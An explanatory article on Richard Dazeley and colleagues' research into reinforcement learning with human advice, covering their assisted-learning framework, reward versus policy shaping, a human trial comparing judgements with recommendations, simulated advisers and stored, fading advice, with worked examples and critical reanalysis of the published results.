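# Richard Dazeley's work on reinforcement learning with human advice

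## How a learning agent can take advice: the assisted reinforcement learning framework

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In the standard setting, the agent learns only from its own experience. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea of people helping a machine back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child, and to John McCarthy, who in 1959 described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn from what people told it.

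Richard Dazeley, a professor at Deakin University in Australia, worked on the modern version of this idea between 2020 and 2022 with Adam Bignold, Francisco Cruz, Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale. Cruz was also at Deakin, and the other three were at Federation University, where Dazeley had worked until 2018. He mainly studies reinforcement learning with several goals at once and its use in keeping AI in line with human aims. He has also published work on rule-based knowledge systems, going back to 2003, and this interest appears again in the group's rule-based advice.

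The advice papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. *Human engagement providing evaluative and informative advice for interactive reinforcement learning*, a trial with human advisers, appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. *An evaluation methodology for interactive reinforcement learning with simulated users* and *Persistent rule-based interactive reinforcement learning* are both from 2021. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), with Matthew Taylor and Tim Brys as additional authors, reviewed the whole area and proposed a common vocabulary for it in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* followed in 2022, with Hung Son Nguyen replacing Foale as an author.

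### Learning from reward alone

A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a charger in cell 5. Its state is the cell it is in, and its two actions are left and right. Reaching the charger brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move brings 0. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Anyone looking at the corridor can see that the best policy is to go right every time, but the robot starts without that information.

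Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pairing of state and action. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each move the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes, and the discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts. If α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every Q-value starts at zero, nothing changes until the robot happens to step from cell 4 into the charger, which raises Q(4, right) to 0.5. On the next run, a step from cell 3 to cell 4 brings no reward but leads to a state now worth 0.5, so Q(3, right) becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On a third run, if the robot walks straight there, Q(2, right) becomes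 about 0.1, as value spreads back from the charger one cell at a time.

The robot also needs to try actions that do not yet have high Q-values. Under the ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

This works well in five cells. A robot that chooses at random needs 20 moves on average to get from cell 1 to the charger, if bumping into the end wall counts as a move. In a corridor of 101 cells the average is about 10,000, and the table gets no useful number until the robot reaches the charger. Adding ten doors, each open or shut, would give even the five-cell corridor 5,120 states. Bignold and colleagues give this growth in the number of states as the main reason for bringing in outside help. Najar and Chetouani add that a robot exploring by itself may get into dangerous situations, and that designers often find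 it hard to write a reward function that anticipates every aspect of a task.

### What counts as outside help

Bignold and colleagues define assisted reinforcement learning as a range of techniques that use external information before, during or after training to improve an agent's performance and let it handle larger problems. They classify information as external or internal by where it came from. Someone who eats some berries, falls ill and concludes that the berries are poisonous has used internal information, because they learned it from their own interaction with the environment. If a friend had warned them beforehand, the same information would have been external.

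In reinforcement learning, the environment normally means everything outside the agent, which includes the friend as well as the berries. An agent could therefore learn how useful the friend's advice is in the same way that it learns everything else, without treating advice as a special case. Bignold and colleagues accept that one could build such an agent, but argue that this would handicap it needlessly, because the designer can tell it from the start that advice is coming, what a word such as "left" means and how to use the advice.

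The reply is sound as engineering, but it makes the boundary depend on what the designer builds in, and some systems fall on both sides. Najar and Chetouani describe work in which a robot starts without knowing what a teacher's gestures mean. It works out their meaning from task rewards while using the gestures to learn the task faster. The robot takes human advice by any ordinary standard, but it also has to learn the adviser's language from scratch.

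### The seven elements

Bignold and colleagues divide the path from adviser to agent into seven elements. Four handle information: the information source, advice interpretation, the external model and the assisted agent. The other three, temporality, advice structure and agent modification, link those four.

The *information source* is most often a person, but it can be another agent, a store of examples, or a designer who writes an extra reward function. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent had to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. Instead of rewarding it only on arrival, the designers added a bonus for cycling towards the goal, and the agent learned faster. The designers were the information source, even though they didn't interact with the agent during training.

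*Temporality* covers when the advice arrives and how often. Planned assistance comes at a set time, usually before training. In a simulated robot football experiment, the defending team received two rules in advance (if you are not near the ball, move closer; if you are near it, do something with it) and played better than a team that started without advice. Interactive assistance can come at any moment. In the Sophie's Kitchen simulation, a person watches an agent learn to bake a cake and can punish it immediately for forgetting the eggs. Someone who plans advice has to think of everything useful beforehand, while an interactive adviser can wait until the agent goes wrong but has to keep watching.

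*Advice interpretation* turns what the source produces into something the agent can use. In Sophie's Kitchen, a person draws a green or red bar, and the program converts its colour into the sign of the reward and its size into the magnitude. In transfer learning, where an agent reuses what it or another agent learned on a different task, interpretation involves matching states of the old task to states of the new one. People mostly did this by hand in the work Bignold and colleagues reviewed.

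*Advice structure* is the resulting form of the advice. It can be as simple as "good" or "bad". A very common form is the state-action pair, which gives the action to take in one state. A rule can cover many states, as in the group's rule-based method, so each interaction provides more information.

The *external model* sits between the source and the agent, and such models differ mainly in whether they store advice. A retained model does, while an immediate model passes the advice on for the current step and then discards it. Storage makes sense when asking again would take more effort than storing the answer, when the advice applies in many states, or when it arrives in pieces. Some systems do both. In earlier work by Cruz and others, a household robot kept what it had learned about actions that led to dead ends, but discarded each of its adviser's suggestions after one use.

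*Agent modification* is the stage at which advice changes the agent or its environment. In interactive work, advice usually changes the reward or the choice of action. It can also change the agent's settings; an adviser who sees the agent repeating itself might raise ε for a while. Or it can change the environment, for instance by starting the agent close to the goal and moving the start further away as the agent improves. Finally, the *assisted agent* is an ordinary reinforcement learner, and Bignold and colleagues require that it keep exploring and learning as usual if no advice ever comes.

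Suppose someone watching the corridor robot in cell 3 says "go right". The source is that person and the timing is interactive. Speech recognition interprets the sound as the action *right*, and pairing it with the robot's position gives the structure (cell 3, right). A retained model stores the pair, whereas an immediate one would drop it after this move. The robot then goes right instead of following its own choice, which is the modification. It lands in cell 4, collects a reward of 0 and updates Q(3, right) by the usual formula. On a first run that value stays at zero, because cell 4 still has no value, but the advice has brought the robot one step closer to the charger, where the first useful value comes from.

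The same terms make established methods easier to compare. The football case is an example of heuristic reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives general rules in advance. Learning from demonstration begins with an expert performing the task. The review's example is the Human-Agent Transfer algorithm, which records the expert's moves, derives rules from them and uses the rules to bias an agent that then learns by itself. In the column for interactive learning, a simulated user is a program that stands in for a human adviser.

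| | Heuristic | Interactive | From demonstration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Human expert in the task | Person or simulated user | Expert who performs the task | Agent with other abilities or another task behind it |
| Timing | Planned | Interactive | Planned | Planned |
| Interpretation | Turn rules into code | Turn speech or key presses into a signal | Recast the demonstration from the agent's viewpoint | Map the old task onto the new one |
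| Structure | Rule | State-action pair | Rules predicting the expert's action | Q-values, rules or a model |
| External model | Retained | Immediate | Retained | Retained |
| Modification | Change the choice of action | Change the reward or the choice | Bias the choice of action | Bias the choice of action |

This follows Bignold and colleagues' summary, but the entry on whether interactive systems keep advice is too simple. According to their text, these systems can either keep or discard it, and the group built some that keep it.

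### Changing the reward or changing the choice

Reward shaping uses advice to add to or subtract from the agent's reward. It is simple to implement but easy to get wrong. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a failure in the bicycle example, where the bonus left the agent riding in circles.

This can happen in the corridor if the robot gets a bonus of 0.5 for every step towards the charger and nothing for a step away. From cell 4, stepping into the charger earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and ends the run. If the robot instead moves back and forth between cells 4 and 3 forever, it earns 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so the robot's best option is to stay out of the charger. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) has a similar calculation for a navigation task, where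 moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells is worth about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as the return for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to make the bonus for moving from s to s′

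F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let the potential be −0.5 for each step still to go, so it is 0 at the charger, −0.5 in cell 4 and −1 in cell 3. Stepping from cell 4 into the charger earns a bonus of 0.5, for a total of 1.5 as before. Stepping back to cell 3 now earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.5 = −0.4, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.55. One lap is worth −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.095, and an endless series of laps is worth 0.095 / 0.19 = 0.5. The bonus adds 0.5 to both courses, so going to the charger is still worth 1 more than circling, as it was without the bonus.

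The result holds generally. Along any path, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the starting state, provided that potentials are bounded and the final state has a potential of zero, because the potential gained on entering each later state cancels against the potential given up on leaving it. The values of all the actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus for transitions between states guarantees this without further knowledge of the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misreading that a loop earns no bonus under this scheme. A loop can earn some, as the 0.095 shows, but the bonuses cannot improve the agent's total from looping relative to its total from any other behaviour. Bignold and colleagues are slightly imprecise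 on this point when they ask for shaped rewards to be "zero-sum".

Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with Q-values set from the potentials, so the bonus is in effect an initial estimate of the Q-values.

A first guess can still mislead the agent. With the potentials above, a robot that bumps into the wall in cell 1 stays where it is but collects a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 each time. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out this effect, which grows with distance from the goal, and predicts that shaping will increase deaths in its navigation task early in training, while the agent still moves almost at random.

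The larger difficulty is that human advice rarely comes as a potential. An adviser who says "good" is judging an action, and a series of such judgements may not cancel out along a path. Bignold and colleagues cite *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) as a way round this problem, but the paper sets out a complication. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, the agent has to add it back when choosing, by taking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Otherwise the ranking of actions may change.

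Policy shaping uses advice to change which action the agent chooses, without changing the reward. "Go right" worked this way in the corridor, but the agent doesn't have to obey advice outright. Najar and Chetouani describe a method that multiplies the agent's own probabilities by those inferred from the adviser's judgements. If the robot's experience gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, and the adviser's record gives left 0.2 and right 0.8, the products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the robot a 0.73 probability of going right. Because the advice adds nothing to the reward, the robot can't collect a bonus by going round in circles.

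Najar and Chetouani conclude that policy shaping has generally performed better than the alternatives. They rely on comparisons by Knox and Stone, who found that methods did better the more directly they affected action selection. Those comparisons used judgements of past actions, so they are weaker evidence about advice that recommends the next action.

### How much the taxonomy adds

The 2021 review reports no experiment of its own, so its value depends on whether its seven elements make useful distinctions. The most useful one is between when advice arrives and what happens to it afterwards. The term "interactive reinforcement learning" refers only to timing, but it is easy to assume that the advice also applies only at the moment it is given. Treating storage as a separate element makes it an obvious next step to build an agent that keeps the advice it receives interactively.

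Najar and Chetouani cover fewer methods in more detail. They leave out learning from demonstration, which Bignold and colleagues include along with transfer learning. But they separate general advice, which holds regardless of the situation, from contextual advice, which the agent has to interpret using its current state. They also distinguish four places where advice can act: the reward, the value estimates, the policy and the individual decision. Bignold and colleagues use "policy shaping" for both overriding one action and rewriting Q-values. This loses detail, because an override leaves the agent's estimates to be corrected by experience, while a bad change to the Q-values puts the error into the estimates themselves. Najar and Chetouani also rank kinds of advice by how much control they give the teacher, and they discuss the effort each demands, which none of the seven elements covers.

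The framework also fits a more recent case, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which concerns shaping rewards that a language model writes. The source is new, but the structure (a reward function) and the modification (reward shaping) are familiar, so a designer at least knows which old problem to look for. These rewards do not follow the potential-based form and lack its guarantee, and the paper warns that when bonuses repeat at every step, an agent can collect more reward by delaying the end of the task.

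*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts without a reward function and learns an estimate of one from human feedback, the approach now common in training language models. Without feedback the agent would have no goal, which conflicts with the requirement that an assisted agent should manage alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods in the 2021 review, also fits this requirement poorly, because it replaces the reward with a model inferred from outside information.

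Metz and colleagues derive nine dimensions of feedback from a survey of 141 papers, among them whether a person means to evaluate, instruct or describe, and whether the feedback concerns one action or the agent's behaviour as a whole. They add seven criteria of quality, including ease, precision and lack of bias. Bignold and colleagues discuss inaccurate advice, but their framework has no separate element for quality, which is probably its most serious gap for anyone choosing between real advisers. The group's other papers help to fill this gap, because Metz and colleagues draw on the human trial and the work on simulated users for several of their criteria, though they do not cite the 2021 framework.

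## Judging the last action or recommending the next: the human trial

Someone watching the corridor robot could give evaluative advice, which judges whether the agent's last action was good or bad, or informative advice, which recommends what it should do next. Saying "good" after the robot steps right is evaluative, and saying "go right" before it moves is informative. The group ran a trial to find out how well people give each kind of advice.

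### The case for each kind

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) sets out the arguments for each kind of advice. People can judge an action without knowing how to solve the task, because they can wait to see its result. Saying yes or no also takes less effort than recommending an action. The paper's example is TAMER, a system in which a person repeatedly approves or disapproves of the agent's actions, and even this minimal help shortened training considerably.

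To recommend an action, the adviser must know the right one beforehand, which gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. But a recommendation can prevent a mistake, whereas a judgement comes after the agent has made it. An agent steered away from an action may never try it, so bad advice can keep it from finding the best policy.

Recommendations can also carry more information. Picking one of n equally likely actions takes log2(n) bits, so a recommendation among eight actions carries three bits. A judgement has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. If an adviser says "wrong" to one of eight actions, any of the other seven could still be right. These figures are upper limits because they assume the adviser never makes a mistake. With only two actions the advantage disappears, because saying "wrong" to one identifies the other as right.

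### Earlier evidence from simulated advisers

Bignold and colleagues took it as established that agents learn faster from recommendations, relying on a 2013 experiment in *Policy Shaping* by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues. The simulated adviser in that experiment only labelled actions "right" or "wrong" after the agent had taken them, and the experiment compared different ways of using those labels. Bignold and colleagues misread it as a comparison between an agent that received recommended actions and one that received judgements.

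The method that Griffith and colleagues proposed, Advise, treats the labels as evidence about which action is best. In its basic form, the probability that an action is a good one is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the share of labels assumed to be correct and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If C = 0.8 and the action has two more "right" labels than "wrong", the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If C = 0.5, it stays at 0.5 however many labels arrive.

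Griffith and colleagues tested this in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, scoring each method on a scale where 0 is the unassisted agent. When the adviser labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while reward shaping scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the adviser labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still led in Frogger but fell slightly behind reward shaping in Pac-Man. The experiment therefore supports a particular way of using judgements, but it did not test whether recommendations are better.

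Krening and Feigh (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, came closer to the right comparison by giving the same advised moves to one simulated agent as recommendations and to another as judgements. The first agent learned faster with advice on 20% of steps than the second did with advice on 98%. But the first agent also reused each recommendation whenever it returned to the same state, and this reuse may explain part of the gap.

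### The trial

Mountain car is a standard test problem in reinforcement learning. A car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. It has to rock back and forth, going higher each time, until it has enough speed. The agent observes the car's position and velocity, and can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. It loses 1 point for every step until the car reaches the top. The group divided position and velocity into 20 bands each, giving 400 states, and used Q-learning. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. The group chose the task partly because this policy is known, so they could check every piece of advice against it.

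Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part, ten judging and ten recommending. Each had a five-minute briefing that included the solution, then advised an agent for one episode (a single run at the task). At every step they had 500 milliseconds to press one of two keys, or they could do nothing. They could change this window by 25%.

Judges used the keys to say yes or no to the agent's last action, which added 1 to its reward or subtracted 1. A yes therefore cancelled the penalty for a step. Recommenders used the keys to choose left or right as the next action, and the agent always took that action. Neither agent kept the advice afterwards. Participants stopped when they thought the agent had learned the task or got tired of advising it.

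The table gives the main results. Accuracy is the share of advice that matched the best policy, and availability is the share of opportunities to give advice that people took. The exact averages come from *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), and the p-values come from the preprint of the trial. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of advice had no effect.

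| Measure | Judging | Recommending | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.5% | 94.9% | 0.00000000002 |
| Availability | 26.9% | 47.3% | 0.110 |
| Steps with advice | Fewer | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Own understanding of the task, before | Higher | Lower | 0.054 |
| Own understanding of the task, after | About the same | About the same | 0.698 |
| How well the agent seemed to follow advice | Less well | Better | 0.115 |

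The recommenders were also more confident that their advice was correct. Most people in both groups were happy with how much time they had spent.

### Which results hold up

Only accuracy and the number of steps with advice meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Bignold and colleagues used 0.1146 instead, citing the small number of participants. That is exactly the p-value for how well the agent seemed to follow advice, which they then counted as significant. A small sample makes real differences harder to detect, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence, and a threshold that matches one of the results to four decimal places looks as if they chose it after the test. Dividing 0.05 by six to allow for the six tests gives a threshold of about 0.008, which only accuracy meets.

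This weakens the conclusion that people recommend more often than they judge. The group argues that the raw number of steps is a poor measure of engagement, because an agent that learns faster finishes sooner and leaves fewer chances to advise it. They prefer availability as a measure, but the difference in availability is one of the results that are not significant at the 0.05 level.

Another problem with the rating of how well the agent followed advice is that one agent obeyed every recommendation immediately, while the other only had its reward adjusted, which might not visibly change its next move. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites an earlier finding that people were more satisfied with teaching an agent when it responded faster and followed their advice more closely. The participants may simply have noticed that one agent was more obedient.

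The accuracy gap is far too large to be due to chance, though each person gave little advice. Across all participants, the average was 9.15 steps with advice. Taken at face value, this means the judges gave about six judgements each, so a single mistake could shift a judge's score by 17 percentage points.

### How much each piece of advice was worth

With two keys in each group, a piece of advice could carry at most one bit either way, so the theoretical advantage of recommendations played no part in this trial. The difference in information comes from accuracy. Suppose that the two possible answers are equally likely to be right, and that advisers make mistakes equally often in both directions. If a share p of the advice is correct, each piece carries

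1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. This gives about 0.71 bits for a recommendation at 94.9% accuracy and 0.0007 bits for a judgement at 48.5%, roughly a thousandth as much.

The assumptions fit the judges badly. On average 66.2% of their judgements were positive, with individuals ranging from 57.1% to 100%, and an untrained agent choosing at random among three actions picks the best one only a third of the time. But a more realistic calculation still shows that the judges scored about what they could have got without looking at the car. Someone who said yes 66.2% of the time regardless of the action would be right in 0.662 × 1/3 + 0.338 × 2/3 of cases, or about 45%. If half the agent's actions were right, the figure would be 50%.

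However, accuracy varied much more among the judges than among the recommenders, and an average can hide useful individuals. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes simulations in which an agent estimated how reliable each adviser was. Advisers helped more the further their accuracy was from 50%, in either direction, because an agent can reverse the advice of someone who is reliably wrong. The agent in the trial could not do this because it treated every judgement as correct.

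Bignold and colleagues interpret the 66.2% as a positive bias, consistent with earlier studies in which people preferred rewarding agents to punishing them. That is plausible, but 50% is the right benchmark only if half of the agent's actions deserved praise, and they do not report how many did.

### Were the judges late?

The group attributes the accuracy gap mainly to latency, the time an adviser takes to decide and press a key. If someone responds too slowly, the advice applies to the agent's following step. This usually does little harm to a recommendation. Someone who means "accelerate right" while the car is rolling right will probably still be correct one step later, because the best action changes only when the car turns round. But a late "no" applies to whatever the agent has just done, and because an untrained agent acts largely at random, it may well be punished for a good move.

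Maps of accuracy across the 400 states fit this explanation. The recommenders made most of their mistakes in the middle of the map, where the best action switches, while the judges' mistakes had no obvious pattern. But if 20 people really gave advice on only about nine steps each, the maps are based on fewer than 200 pieces of advice.

Latency would also have to affect almost every judgement to explain the whole gap. Suppose judgements made on time were as accurate as the recommendations, and late ones were right half the time. Even if only one judgement in ten were on time, average accuracy would be about 54%, well above the 48.5% observed. The researchers recorded how long each response took but did not compare the times of the two groups of participants. They could also have matched each judgement to the action one step earlier and checked whether accuracy went up.

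Bignold and colleagues mention another possibility, that judging was harder here. A recommender could follow the rule from the briefing and mostly ignore what the agent was doing. A judge had half a second to see which action the agent had chosen and compare it with the rule.

The judges may also have meant something different by "good". MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people's judgements of an action depend on how the learner is behaving at the time. A teacher might praise a mediocre move from a beginner and criticise the same move later. That praise would count as a mistake in the trial, even though it could be sensible teaching.

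### Beyond the mountain car

This task suits recommenders unusually well because the best action stays the same for many steps, there are only two directions to suggest, and everyone had just heard the solution. In a maze where the right turn differs at every junction, a late recommendation could be as harmful as a late judgement. If the agent waited for its adviser, judges would be at much less of a disadvantage. The trial also doesn't test the situation where the case for judging is strongest, when people can recognise a good result but don't know which action would produce it.

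Another user study partly matches the trial's results. Krening and Feigh had 24 people without machine-learning expertise train one agent by spoken recommendations and another by spoken judgements. Participants found the agent trained by recommendations less frustrating and more intelligent, and it took less time to train. But they gave both agents about the same amount of advice, which conflicts with the claim that people recommend more often. The two agents also used advice in different ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the kind of advice. It does weaken the group's statement that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied how people engage with both.

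*CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, an option between judging and recommending in which a person picks from a few simple choices to indicate how an action should change, without having to supply the best action. The paper argues that this is easier than recommending and more informative than a score. If that is right, the choice between judging and recommending matters less than the trial suggests, because a designer can ask for a direction of improvement instead. A proper test would compare all three kinds of feedback with the same agent and measure both accuracy and effort.

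### Turning people into simulated users

Human trials are slow and expensive, and participants get better at a task with practice, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) proposes using simulated users for early tests, though not as a full replacement for people. The method has three phases: build a model of the adviser, build the agent that will take its advice, then vary the adviser's traits and measure how the agent performs.

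The paper lists seven such traits. Accuracy, availability and latency are the same as in the trial. Reward bias is a preference for praise or criticism. Knowledge level is how much of the task the adviser understands. Cognitive bias refers to preconceptions that lead advisers to concentrate on the parts of the task they know. Concept drift occurs when the adviser and the agent start to pursue different goals.

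The paper's own example varies only two of the seven. A simulated judge approves when the mountain car accelerates in the direction it is already moving. The judge's accuracy and availability are each set from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%, which gives 36 simulated users. The group ran 100 experiments with each, far more than they could have run with people.

Bignold and colleagues turned the trial's averages into fixed user profiles for their work on stored advice. "Realistic" users have the accuracy and availability measured in the trial, "optimistic" users are perfect on both, and "pessimistic" users have half the realistic values.

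| Profile | Judging: accuracy | Judging: availability | Recommending: accuracy | Recommending: availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic | 48.470% | 26.860% | 94.870% | 47.316% |
| Pessimistic | 24.235% | 13.430% | 47.435% | 23.658% |

The three decimal places suggest more precision than ten people per group can provide. Halving the accuracy also produces a judge who is right only 24% of the time. This judge is wrong so consistently that, by the formula above, each judgement carries about 0.2 bits, far more than a realistic judge's. An agent programmed to reverse the advice could do well, but one that follows it will do worse than with random judgements. The pessimistic judge therefore resembles someone giving deliberately bad advice more than someone who is tired or confused.

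The profiles also leave out much of what the trial found about how people advise. The recommenders' mistakes clustered where the car turns round, but a simulated user makes mistakes at random. Every simulated judge with the realistic profile has the same accuracy, although the human judges varied widely. This goes against the methodology paper's own guidance that simulated users should not simply reproduce average behaviour.

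Having a simulated adviser speak at random times can be just as misleading. In one of Krening and Feigh's simulations, the adviser spoke on a random 20% of steps, and the agent followed each recommendation for five steps. The agent spent many episodes banging into walls because the adviser rarely spoke at the right moment. A person would have stepped in almost at once, and Krening and Feigh note that if they had trusted the simulation, they might have rejected a setting that works well with people.

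## Storing advice, generalising it and letting it fade

In the human trial, neither agent kept any advice. A recommender who pressed "right" when the car was in one state had to press it again the next time the car was in that state. Bignold and colleagues argue that having to keep watching and repeating advice wastes the adviser's time. In their 2021 paper on persistent advice, they tested agents that store advice and reuse it without asking again.

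### Why an agent can't just keep everything

Stored judgements can distort the reward. Suppose someone says "good" when the corridor robot steps right from cell 3, and the robot stores this as a bonus of 1 for every repeat of the move. As with the step bonus in the earlier example, the robot then does better by moving back and forth between cells 4 and 3, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, than by entering the charger for 1. A person giving this praise live would eventually stop, but the stored bonus continues for as long as the robot repeats the move. It also lacks the potential-based form that would make it harmless.

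Stored advice can trap the agent. If the adviser mistakenly says "go left" in cell 3 and the robot always obeys, it will never get past cell 3 to reach the charger, so it will never have the experience that would show the advice was wrong.

Bignold and colleagues consider either finding and deleting the wrong advice or dropping all advice after a while. They reject the first option because identifying wrong advice would require a full solution to the task, which would make a learning agent unnecessary. That claim is too strong, since the simulations with several advisers described earlier estimated each adviser's reliability without a full solution. But dropping all advice is simpler, and it deals with both problems, because a bonus that fades to nothing can't distort the reward permanently.

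### Probabilistic policy reuse

The group lets advice fade by using probabilistic policy reuse, a method that Fernández and Veloso published in 2006. At each step, the agent goes through three options in order:

1. If the adviser recommends an action now, the agent takes it and stores it with the current state.
2. If the adviser is silent but the agent has stored advice for this state, it follows that advice with a probability that starts at 80%.
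3. Otherwise it uses the ε-greedy rule, with ε = 0.1 in the mountain car.

For judgements, the agent adds the stored reward with the same falling probability.

The probability "decreases by 5% each episode", which could mean that the agent subtracts five percentage points or multiplies by 0.95. If it subtracts, the probability goes from 80% to 75% to 70% and reaches zero after 16 episodes. If it multiplies, the probability goes from 80% to 76% to 72.2%, and is still about 35% after 16 episodes and 6% after 50. After 16 episodes, a corridor robot with the bad advice "go left" stored for cell 3 would no longer follow it under the first reading, but would still follow it on about one visit in three under the second.

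The paper is also inconsistent about fresh advice. According to the text, the agent always follows a recommendation on the step when it arrives. In the pseudocode, however, the rule-based agent can replace the recommended action with a random one after receiving the advice. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, this would override about 7% of fresh recommendations, because a third of the random choices would match the advice. Bignold and colleagues kept this order of steps in the journal version, and it isn't clear which description matches the program they ran.

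### Results in the mountain car

The group tested stored advice in the mountain car with the six simulated users based on the human trial. They ran each agent 100 times, with 500 episodes per run and at most 1,000 steps per episode.

The first test compared an agent that let stored advice fade with one that always obeyed it. Both used the realistic recommender, who is right 94.9% of the time. The agent that always obeyed did well for a few episodes, then got worse as wrong advice accumulated, until it could no longer build enough speed to climb the hill. At that accuracy, 255 stored recommendations would include about 13 wrong ones. The agent with fading advice did better than both the agent that always obeyed and one with no adviser.

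The adviser couldn't correct those mistakes because a simulated user can't advise again on a state that already has stored advice. This rule also limits the agent to 400 recommendations, one per state, or 1,200 judgements, one per state-action pair. Much of the fall in the amount of advice therefore comes from the experiment's design.

According to the paper, the realistic recommender's interactions fell from 134,590 to 255, but 134,590 is almost certainly the total number of steps. The pessimistic judge is reported to have given advice 500,499 times, although it gave advice on only 13.4% of steps. That would take 3.7 million steps, and 500 episodes of 1,000 steps allow only 500,000. The table below gives estimates of the actual amount of advice, calculated by multiplying each published figure by the adviser's availability.

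| Simulated user | Published figure, advice discarded | Likely pieces of advice, advice discarded | Pieces of advice, advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging, optimistic | 58,355 | 58,355 | 668 |
| Judging, realistic | 486,503 | about 130,700 | 117 |
| Judging, pessimistic | 500,499 | about 67,200 | 47 |
| Recommending, optimistic | 54,083 | 54,083 | 253 |
| Recommending, realistic | 134,590 | about 63,700 | 255 |
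| Recommending, pessimistic | 193,170 | about 45,700 | 63 |

The realistic recommender still gave about 250 times less advice when the agent stored it. But the correction removes another finding in the paper, that advisers who speak less often give more advice in total because their agents take longer to learn. In the corrected figures, the pessimistic recommender gave the least advice of the three.

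Storing advice helped most with the realistic recommender. The agent that discarded advice learned faster than one without an adviser, but the agent that stored it learned almost immediately. With the optimistic recommender, storing advice made no difference to learning speed, because that adviser was always present and always right.

Storing advice made the pessimistic recommender more harmful. Its advice is right 47.4% of the time and is given on 23.7% of steps, so an agent that discards advice follows a wrong recommendation on about 12% of steps. When an agent that stores advice returns to an advised state, it initially follows a wrong recommendation about 42% of the time. The low count of 63 probably results from this, because a car stuck in one part of the valley rarely enters a state where it hasn't already received advice.

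### Why did near-chance judgements seem to help?

Most surprisingly, an agent that stored the realistic judge's judgements learned faster than one with no adviser, although this judge is right less than half the time (48.5%). An agent that discarded the judgements never found the best solution and took an average of about 973 steps per episode, if the published figure is a count of steps.

Bignold and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to remember advice and later disregard it. Disregarding advice explains how it avoided harm. The agent that discarded advice kept receiving judgements from its adviser for all 500 episodes, so nearly random bonuses and penalties changed its reward on 27% of steps throughout. The agent that stored advice received only 117 judgements and soon stopped using them, which made it almost an unassisted agent. The benefit may therefore have come from ignoring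 the adviser and had little to do with storage. A useful comparison would have been an agent that discarded advice and ignored its adviser after the first 16 episodes.

This still doesn't explain why it beat the unassisted agent. One possibility is that a fixed bonus, even a random one, leads the agent to favour the same action each time it returns to a state, and in this task keeping to one direction builds more speed than switching back and forth. The gap could also be due to chance, as the paper reports no statistical test of it. Testing a simulated judge who was right exactly half the time would help to settle this. If that judge helped just as much, the content of the judgements couldn't be the reason.

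### Storing a rule instead of a list

Even if the agent remembers all the advice it gets, an adviser who advises on one state at a time has to give the same simple advice, to accelerate in the direction the car is moving, about 250 times. One rule could cover all those states. But people rarely think of every exception beforehand, and two rules may conflict, so the agent needs a way to combine and correct rules.

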